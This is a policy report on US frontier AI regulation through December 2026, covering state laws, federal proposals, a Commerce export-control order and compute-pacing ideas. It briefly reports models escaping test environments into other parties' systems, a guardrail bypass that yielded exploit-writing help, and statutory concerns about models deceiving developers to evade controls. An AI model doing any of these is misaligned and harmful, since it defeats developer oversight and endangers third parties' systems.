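# Heavy regulation of frontier AI: whether it would slow innovation, and how AI companies' dealings with government shape it

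## Frontier AI companies and the rules they face

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and software, analyze data and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. Only a few companies have the money and hardware to train them. The main American ones, often called frontier labs, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. For years these companies were subject to the same general laws as other software firms, such as those on consumer protection, privacy and liability for harm. Since 2024, governments have begun to write rules specifically for frontier AI, and the companies disagree with officials and with one another about how strict those rules should be and who should make them.

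The dispute involves three questions. Would heavy rules, or rules that differ between jurisdictions, slow innovation? How do companies affect the rules by helping officials write them or by fighting them? What kinds of coordination among companies or among governments could avoid needless costs?

Much of the argument over whether regulation slows innovation goes wrong because people don't specify whether "innovation" means better models, new products built on existing models, or new firms entering the market. The same rule can affect these differently. A compulsory test before release would delay a better model but hardly affect a start-up selling legal software built on last year's model. A reporting duty with a high fixed cost might not affect Google's research but still deter a small company from training a large model of its own.

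### What counts as a frontier model

A law that regulates frontier AI must define which models it covers. The most influential definition comes from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The statute's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. This kind of cut-off is called a compute threshold. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros.

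A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the scale. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^26 operations. California counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

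Compute appeals to legislators because a company can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can make a fair guess from the number of chips and how long they ran. But it measures the effort that goes into training a model rather than the danger the model poses. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold may match the abilities that worried legislators in a model above it. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The statute also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

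A developer above the compute threshold becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, only if it and its affiliates also had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The legislature's stated aim was to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and face only the lighter duties, which is relevant to any claim that such laws keep new firms out.

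### Why governments treat these models apart

Developers of ordinary software mostly know what it can do because they wrote its functions. A general-purpose model acquires abilities during training, and its developers discover many of them only through later testing. The same ability can help a security engineer or a criminal.

SB 53 targets a narrow set of very large harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes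 risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. It also leaves out biased decisions, lost jobs and harm to children from chatbots, some of which states address in separate laws.

These dangers were largely forecasts when California legislated in 2025, but events in 2026 made them more concrete. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyber operations. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI, but after the announcement some of them considered a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's, under which companies would need permission before releasing a model.

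There is some evidence for loss of control as well. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other parties' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. Mascellino mentions no deaths or large losses from any of these incidents, so they are much less serious than the catastrophes in the California statute. But they show that a model can get out of a test environment, the first step in many of the scenarios that worry legislators.

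### The basic tools

Most frontier AI rules so far require companies to disclose information rather than ask permission. The central document is the safety framework, a company's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. It covers, for example, which abilities the company would treat as dangerous, what it does when a model shows them, and how it protects the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a stolen copy. Companies also publish a document with each new model, usually called a model card or system card, that includes safety test results.

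Frameworks began as voluntary documents. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt, after years of such commitments, to let the public monitor them and the state enforce them. How much the public learns still depends on the company. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with the California law by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its practices only in general terms.

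An incident report is a notice to government of a serious safety failure. Which failures count as serious depends on how the law is written. In California, a developer must report the theft of model weights or a loss of control of a model if either results in death or bodily injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Deception must be reported if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. On a plain reading, the law may not require a report when a model escapes a test environment and enters another company's computers, if nobody is hurt and the model did not deceive its developer.

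In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a company's safety practices are adequate and whether the company follows them. Audits are meant to stop the other duties from becoming box-checking, but they are known to be weaker when the company chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects such auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble, unless a regulator licenses them and sets minimum standards.

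Pre-release testing means evaluating a model's dangerous abilities before customers can use it. In the federal government, this work falls partly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that is not a regulator.

### Who makes the rules in the United States

States have moved first in passing laws on frontier AI, and these laws reach companies based elsewhere if they do business in the state. Governors have shaped the laws as much as legislators have. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, more ambitious bill in 2024 and then convened an expert group to work out a policy framework. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while complaining that it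 lacked "adequate specificity", and had already agreed changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that those changes brought the act into line with California's law.

The states' weak point is regulatory capacity. New York gave its Department of Financial Services the power to write detailed rules under the act, but Illinois requires audits without giving any agency explicit power to set standards for them. Bullock argues that no state can match the federal government's experience running complex technical programs, and that the federal government will handle serious national security work in any case. Bullock openly favors stronger federal safety rules, but the argument about capacity doesn't depend on that preference.

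Congress can legislate for the whole country and override state law, which is called preemption. A federal law may set a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which doesn't. How much state law survives depends on the wording of the federal law, and courts often judge a state law by its effect rather than its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law reserved to the federal government. A state can also choose to defer to federal rules. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI, though two House members circulated a draft in 2026.

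The president can act faster, by executive order, but an order mainly directs federal agencies. It cannot impose general duties on private companies without some statute behind it, and the next president can revoke it. President Trump revoked President Biden's large 2023 AI order when he took office. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists that order as defunct and as having applied primarily to the government. Trump's 2026 order called for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test models for offensive cyber abilities.

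Agencies can also use powers that Congress gave them earlier for other purposes. This is the least predictable route, and it produced the most drastic federal intervention of 2026. On June 12 the administration used export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. Bullock writes that, in practice, the order meant withdrawing the model from the public altogether. He calls the legal basis potentially questionable and notes that the company had no due process. The order also shows how a rule can restrict one kind of innovation but not another. It cut off customers and the products they were building on Fable 5, but it did not in itself stop Anthropic from training its next model.

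American companies that sell in Europe also face the European Union's AI Act, which was adopted in 2024 and applies directly, as a single text, in all 27 member states. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher, so a model can fall under the EU's stricter duties without counting as a frontier model in California. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

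### The position in December 2026

- September 29, 2025: California enacts SB 53. It has been in force since January 2026.
- March 27, 2026: Hochul signs the final version of the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must register by that date, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened.
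- July 6, 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement waits until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).
- September 29, 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia sign a White House accord on safety controls. It is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalized self-regulation.
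- December 2026: There is still no comprehensive federal statute. The outgoing Republican-led Congress declined to pass restrictive AI legislation, as AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports.
- January 2027: Democrats take control of Congress. They plan to make AI regulation a priority and will face stiff opposition from the Trump administration, according to McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*.

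Only one of the three state laws, California's, is in force as the year ends, so no company has yet had to comply with all three at once. Lawyers who advise the companies describe the combined effect of the laws differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as adding to an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are partly right, because the other two states borrowed heavily from California's text and then added requirements of their own.

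## What makes a regulatory regime heavy

A regime is heavy when it imposes large costs, long delays or unpredictable official decisions on the companies it covers. It can impose one of these burdens without the others. For example, a law can require hundreds of pages of reports without delaying a release, while a government department can take a product off the market overnight with a short letter. Regimes are therefore easier to compare by looking separately at how much a company must do to comply, whether it must do so before or after releasing a model, how much discretion officials have, and how severe the penalties are.

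### Four sources of burden

The most visible factor is the amount of work a regime requires. Anthropic's proposal for federal law, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), would require large developers to publish a safety framework, a system card with each materially more capable model, and a risk report at least every six months. They would also have to certify their compliance every year, report serious incidents within 15 days, and regularly attack their own systems to find weaknesses. How much work this adds depends on what companies already do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that the state laws that passed were modest and mirror industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. A company that already publishes a safety framework would have little extra work under a law requiring one, though it could no longer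 choose to stop.

The timing of a rule matters because a company earns nothing from a model it cannot yet sell. Reporting after release takes staff time, while a test required before release also costs the company revenue for as long as the test lasts. Rules can also apply earlier, before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and whether they do can depend on how they define their terms. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a July bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A duty that starts with deployment in this sense does not apply while only the company's own engineers use the model, even if that lasts for months.

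Discretion is officials' freedom to decide case by case. A power to stop models that pose an "unacceptable risk" gives them a great deal of it, while a compute threshold gives them almost none, since a company can work out in advance whether the law covers it. Vague drafting can also create discretion that no one intended. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, lists the areas in which companies should evaluate "severe risk" but does not say how large a risk must be to count as severe. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in a critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the blueprint's provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on this term. She expects similar trouble over which incidents companies must report. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the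 term "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

Officials who have discretion to adjust rules can drop a test that turns out to be useless. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that detailed AI rules written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the most important risks, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. But a company cannot count on officials to change the rules, and it has to raise money and sign contracts before it knows what they will decide.

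Penalties determine how much the other burdens matter. Under California's SB 53, a violation can cost up to $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just over the law's $500 million threshold, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. Anthropic's proposal would scale penalties with global revenue and raise them for repeated violations. An agency could also seek to bar a company from deploying further models until it corrects a violation, which could cost a fast-growing company far more than a fine.

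Lawsuits add to the exposure. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a company that complies with AI legislation should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care.

A regime can be heavy in one of these respects and light in another. SB 53 requires a fair amount of documentation, but no official can use it to hold back a model, and the fines are small for the companies it covers. A licensing law might require only one application per model and still be far heavier if the agency could take a year to answer or refuse without giving reasons.

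### From disclosure to the power to block

Proposals for regulating frontier AI range from measures that only inform the public to measures that limit how fast companies develop new models. The mildest is disclosure, which SB 53 mostly relies on. Amodei presents it as a way to learn what to regulate, since legislators can later use the evidence to write rules for the risks that prove serious. Anthropic supported the California, New York and Illinois laws for this reason. Disclosure puts little burden on companies and leaves every decision about a model with the company that built it.

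Audits differ in what the auditor has to judge. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a large developer would hire an independent party every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework and the other legal requirements. Khan objects that such an audit does not test whether the company's public reports are complete or whether it had good reason to redact parts of them. A company with an undemanding framework could also pass just by following it.

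Under Anthropic's version, each developer would have to engage an evaluator within six months of the law's enactment and give it access to the company's most capable models and unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's main conclusions, and the company could restrict publication only to protect confidential information. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might shop around for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Although the evaluator could not stop a release, this would burden companies more than a compliance audit, mainly because they would lose control over what the public hears about their models.

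Mandatory government testing is the next step up. OpenAI's blueprint, published on June 2, 2026, would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. The requirement would start only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI would test each model's dangerous abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

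This design is fairly heavy in its timing but gives officials little discretion. The statutory deadline caps the delay, so a company could plan around it. Khan considers the limited discretion and the deadline the proposal's main weakness. A testing duty without the power to withhold permission is, in her words, "closer to 'advisory'", and because permission is automatic once the deadline passes, the rule restrains companies least when the agency is most overloaded. Publicity and later liability might make a developer more careful about ordinary harms, but neither would undo a catastrophe. She proposes replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension, or funding that keeps pace with the number of evaluations. A draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and she thinks the main shortage at that level would be of experts, whom the companies can pay more.

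The disagreement is over who should bear the burden when the government is slow. OpenAI's rule exposes the public to untested models, while a rule with no deadline would make companies and their customers wait. Khan's extension divides the burden between the two groups, and a legislature could set its length according to how dangerous it thinks the models are.

Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block or reverse a model's release if testing showed an unacceptable risk. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. A qualified third party would test each model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a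 private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September, Senate negotiators wanted their own draft to include a power to block unsafe models.

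Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published with the essay, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's. The spending test would also cover a well-funded start-up with little revenue, which is exempt from California's heavier duties.

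Much of the proposal deals with how to limit the blocking power. Under one option, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could not act on its own assessment of a model's risk. It could act only if it found one of four things:

- The company had not completed or published the required documents or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
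- The company's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in use.

Under another option, the agency would have to sue for any remedy. It could impose temporary measures when a catastrophe was imminent, but these would lapse unless a court upheld them within a set period. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike. Anthropic offers these as options for legislators to combine, and accepts that legislators might start with something lighter.

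In October the company circulated a draft bill with a narrower trigger. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same thresholds. Such a rule would carry a very severe sanction but give officials little discretion to impose it. A company confident that its model could not cause harm on that scale might reasonably consider this rule lighter than a modest licensing scheme with vague criteria.

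### Limits on the pace of development

Tests and audits may slow a company down, but that is a side effect. If a two-month safety test could be done equally well in a week, everyone would be better off. Some recent proposals are meant to slow development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when companies in a given jurisdiction develop AI above a specified level of capability. The delay is the intended benefit of such a rule, because it gives safety research and the rest of society time to prepare. Supporters of a pacing rule already agree that it slows development, so the useful objections are that the time gained is not worth the drawbacks, or that the rule does not gain much time.

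Amodei moved to this position during the fall. In September, he published an essay calling for slower capability gains. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI systems, and pacing the frontier in general. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

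The outline goes further than the June proposal. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it. The embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release, through a well-defined administrative process that Amodei hopes would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

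In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the power to block training. But Lifland doubts that any process could remove contested judgment calls, because the science of assessing these risks is still too weak. If that is right, the power will involve wide discretion however carefully Congress drafts it. Lifland accepts this as better than leaving companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

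The speed limit is the most concrete part of the outline. AI companies already use their models to write code and make training more efficient, and the resulting models can do more of this work. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could eventually run without human intervention or understanding, and Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let that happen. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could later lengthen the period substantially. That power is a notable change from June, when Anthropic put much effort into limiting an agency's discretion, although a company would at least know the length of the wait before it began training.

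A waiting period requires little paperwork and, as worded, would not stop a company from selling the new model in the meantime. The company could also keep doing research with its previous model. The effect on AI progress is therefore hard to infer from the length of the wait. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from very wide ranges.

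Dewi Gould and J Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months. They say the effect is small because the model already in use is only slightly behind the one that has to wait. Their calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so the similar results are not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock consider the delay too short. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, and four months is much less than that.

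Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shortfall from the recommended 60 to 90 days to investors and competition, since a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's group calculates that this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly low. Other research continues during those six weeks. A rule can therefore delay one stage of a company's work for a long time while slowing overall progress much less.

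A limit on computing power would slow development more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, that an independent auditor verify the figures, and that a law cap the share used to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the period of rapid self-improvement by a year. In their illustrative disclosure, a company spends 64% of its computing power on such research, so the cap would force it to move about half of its total capacity to other uses. They suggest using that capacity to serve customers and do safety research. Better models would arrive later, but companies that build products on existing models might find those models cheaper or easier to get.

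The fifth principle in Amodei's outline lies between a safety test and a deliberate slowdown. The government would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without corresponding improvements in safety and security. The delay would depend on how quickly a company's safety work advanced, and a company that kept up might lose no time. Lifland prefers compute caps. One advantage is that auditors can measure computing power, whereas under Amodei's principle officials would have to judge whether a company's safety measures were good enough.

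### The export-control order of June 2026

The measures so far are all laws or proposed laws, but the order that took Fable 5 off the market was a letter. The Commerce Department sent it to Anthropic on June 12, 2026, two days after Amodei published his aviation proposal, and it covered Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring the models or giving any foreign person access to them. This applied anywhere in the world, including to foreign citizens who worked for Anthropic in the United States.

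According to the press reports that Mayer Brown relies on, the trigger was another American company's warning to senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safety guardrails. A user who bypassed the guardrails could get the models to search for unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* relays Anthropic's position that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

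The government used an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce tells a company that it needs a license for a particular activity. Commerce fairly regularly sends these letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers. The government does not publish the letters, and they take effect without a public comment period or a hearing. Willful violations of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind them, can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a company that receives a letter has good reason to comply before disputing it.

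Anthropic had no time to prepare, and on the day of the order it announced that it was disabling both models for every user, including Americans. The company said it could not technically block only foreign persons at such short notice. An online service may know which company holds an account and where that company is registered, but it seldom knows the citizenship of each employee who uses the account.

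The government then relaxed the restrictions in stages, and the whole episode lasted 18 days. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter included no exemption for Fable 5, the model the general public had been using.

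OpenAI was affected too. On June 26 it announced that, at the government's request, it would at first release its next models, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. Mayer Brown, which quotes the announcement without naming the company, reports that the developer had shown the government what the models could do and given it the partners' names. OpenAI called the limit a "short-term step" and said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

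This was formally voluntary, like the testing program in Trump's executive order earlier that month. But OpenAI received the request while a Commerce Department order was keeping its main rival's models offline. OpenAI had argued in its blueprint that a government evaluator should not be able to block a release. Whether or not the Commerce order influenced OpenAI's answer, a company in that position has to consider what might follow a refusal.

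### Reasons for the order and objections to it

The case for the order rests on the danger and on the lack of other tools. If the models could find unknown software flaws and write attack code for anyone who knew the bypass, each day of access gave criminals and foreign intelligence services more time to use the bypass. Commerce's first legal ground was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Its second was a regulation that lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, which is skeptical of much of the order, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for seeing such a risk.

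The legal objections are substantial. Commerce appears to have treated the model itself as a controlled technology, whereas earlier rules covered only a model's weights or source code. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, but the letter did not identify any item that the models were necessary for.

Commerce also treated remote access as an export. When someone in Toronto uses a model on a server in the United States, the model stays on the server and only text crosses the border. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce said that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions, which were still on the department's website in June. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce authority over remote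 access, and it would hardly be needed if the department already had that authority.

Another problem is that the letter covered every foreign person from any country and for any use, while the regulation on military intelligence names particular countries. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory powers.

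Just Security also raises a concern about equal treatment. The government did not explain why it had acted against Anthropic alone, and some observers suspected a connection with the company's dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year. They may be wrong, but without published reasons, neither Anthropic nor its competitors could check that suspicion or tell what a company would have to do to avoid the same treatment.

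The order also came from an administration that had promised light regulation. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's AI export rule, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation". That rule was long and burdensome, but companies could at least read it and prepare.

### Whether an order is heavier than a written rule

By the four measures, the order imposed an unusual mix of burdens. It required no regular reports, but it took effect immediately and left almost everything to officials' judgment.

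| Measure | Work for the company | When it applies | Officials' discretion | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Framework, model documents, incident reports | At release and afterwards | Little | Up to $1 million per violation |
| CAISI testing as OpenAI proposes | Government test and a published response | Before release, up to a deadline | Can advise but not block | Amounts left open |
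| Blocking power as Anthropic proposes | Reports and outside evaluation | Before and after release | Limited, under one option, to listed violations | Fines tied to revenue, bans on deployment |
| The order of June 12 | A license for any foreign access | After release, on the same day | Very wide | Criminal penalties under export law |

By the simplest measure, lost time, the order was lighter than many written rules would be. It took two models from one company offline for 18 days or less. A law that made every developer wait 60 days before every release would cause far more delay in total. If a company thinks there is a one in five chance that officials will take its next model off the market for 18 days, its expected loss is 3.6 days of sales, a small fraction of the 60 days it would lose under such a law.

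But this calculation uses the length of the shutdown, which nobody knew on June 12. Anthropic and its customers did not know whether it would last a week or a year, or what would end it. A company that faces a fixed 60-day wait can schedule its launch and hiring around it, and its customers lose nothing because they have not yet built anything on the new model. A sudden withdrawal hits customers who already depend on the model, and they can protect themselves only by not relying too heavily on any one supplier. Companies also can't reduce the risk by behaving well if they don't know what standard officials are applying.

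For each day it is in force, a discretionary order is heavier than a strict written rule, and most of the extra burden falls on businesses that build products on frontier models. A country with occasional orders may still have a lighter regime than one with strict statutes, depending on how often officials issue the orders and how long they last. A single episode provides little evidence about either. If orders became routine, companies would start asking officials for permission before each release, which would create a licensing system without published criteria or deadlines.

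Written rules, by contrast, can be too slow in an emergency. Under the more cautious options in Anthropic's June proposal, an agency that learned of a dangerous bypass would have to show that the company or its evaluator had found a significant risk, and then go to court. That might take several days, during which attackers could use the model. Anthropic therefore included temporary measures that lapse unless a court upholds them. These would let officials act as quickly as Commerce did in June, but the government would have to defend its reasons before a judge soon afterwards.

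Commerce could also use its existing powers more predictably without new legislation. Mayer Brown suggests that once the department has identified the technical features that concern it, it could publish a control on all models with those features, so that other developers would know whether theirs were covered. Just Security doubts that this alone would be enough. It argues that private one-off directives may be the only tool Commerce has unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules for AI. A company that opposes every statute in the hope of a lighter regime therefore risks being regulated by such directives instead.

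## Whether regulation slows innovation

The argument that regulation slows innovation has three premises:

- Rules raise a company's costs, delay its products or make its future harder to predict.
- Companies respond by investing less, releasing fewer products or never starting.
- Nothing makes up for the loss, such as greater trust from customers or accidents that the rules prevent.

Each premise can be true of one rule and false of another. Studies of other industries give good reason to think that companies respond to regulatory burdens, though how much they respond is often disputed. The studies offer much less evidence on whether a rule's benefits make up for any lost innovation, because most measure only innovation.

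### What compliance costs a frontier lab

The main expense of complying with a disclosure law such as SB 53 is staff time. A company that assigned 30 people to compliance, at $500,000 each including overheads, would spend $15 million a year, which is probably a high estimate. That is 3% of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold and 0.03% for one with revenue of $50 billion. It would be 1.5% of research spending for a company at the $1 billion research-spending threshold in Anthropic's proposed federal law.

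An approval system would cost more, and medical devices give an idea of how much. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) cites an average cost of about $24 million to get a device through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when the manufacturer only has to show that it resembles one already on sale, and about $75 million when clinical trials are required. If approval of a frontier model cost $75 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.15% of that revenue on each approval. The company with the $1 billion research budget would spend 7.5% of that budget, which might well change its plans.

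Safety work also uses computing power that a company could otherwise spend on improving its models. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative disclosure, 64% of a company's computing power goes to research on new capabilities and 4% to all other research, including safety. If a testing rule doubled that 4% and the company took the whole increase from capabilities research, that research would lose about a sixteenth of its computing power. This loss would be noticeable but small compared with the effect of the compute cap that Larsen and Dean propose.

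Money is therefore unlikely to be the main burden for the largest companies. Delay and uncertainty matter more, and research on medical devices has measured the delay. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) compared the first company to enter a new category of high-risk device with the companies that followed. Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process, which implies a wait of about 28 months for pioneers and 21 for followers. Stern estimates that this delay adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

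Stern found that the time pioneers waited for approval of a medical device had little to do with how novel the technology was, and that approval times fell considerably once the FDA published objective guidelines. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*, Stern looked at guidance for nine types of device and found that later applicants got approval about 40%, or 6.1 months, faster. Much of the delay apparently came from companies and officials not knowing what an application should contain, rather than from regulators needing time to understand a new technology.

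This finding applies to frontier AI better than most, at least for proposals that require testing or permission before release. A company that trains the most capable model is a pioneer each time, so under a similar system it would usually face the longer wait. The remedy also applies, since CAISI could shorten the process without making the tests easier if it published its test methods and passing standards before companies finished training. A device category can last for decades, so guidance written once helps many applicants, but tests for AI models go out of date quickly, and officials would have to keep rewriting the guidance.

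Nuclear power is the usual warning about what regulation can do to an industry, though its record is more complicated. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined the construction costs of 107 American plants. Costs more than doubled with each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity, whereas most industries expect costs to fall with experience. Indirect costs, such as engineering services and on-site supervision, accounted for 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987.

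Safety rules caused part of this. A 1988 account in the Energy Department's cost database lists a growing number of safety rules, repeated design changes in response, rework on site and low morale among workers. But Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that the cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017 "due only in part to safety regulations". Falling labor productivity also contributed. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that might be expected to blame the regulator, says it is hard to separate the effect of regulation from the effects of management problems and design decisions.

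The clearest lesson is that changing the rules during a project can slow it. The Cato article describes unstable rules that forced builders to redo finished work, and Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* links part of the fall in productivity to design changes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered during construction. A company can revise software far more cheaply than a concrete building, so cost increases like those in nuclear construction seem unlikely for documents, tests or safeguards. Pretraining is different because a company commits a large amount of computing power to a single run, and it might have to repeat part of that run if officials changed the requirements halfway through.

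### How companies respond

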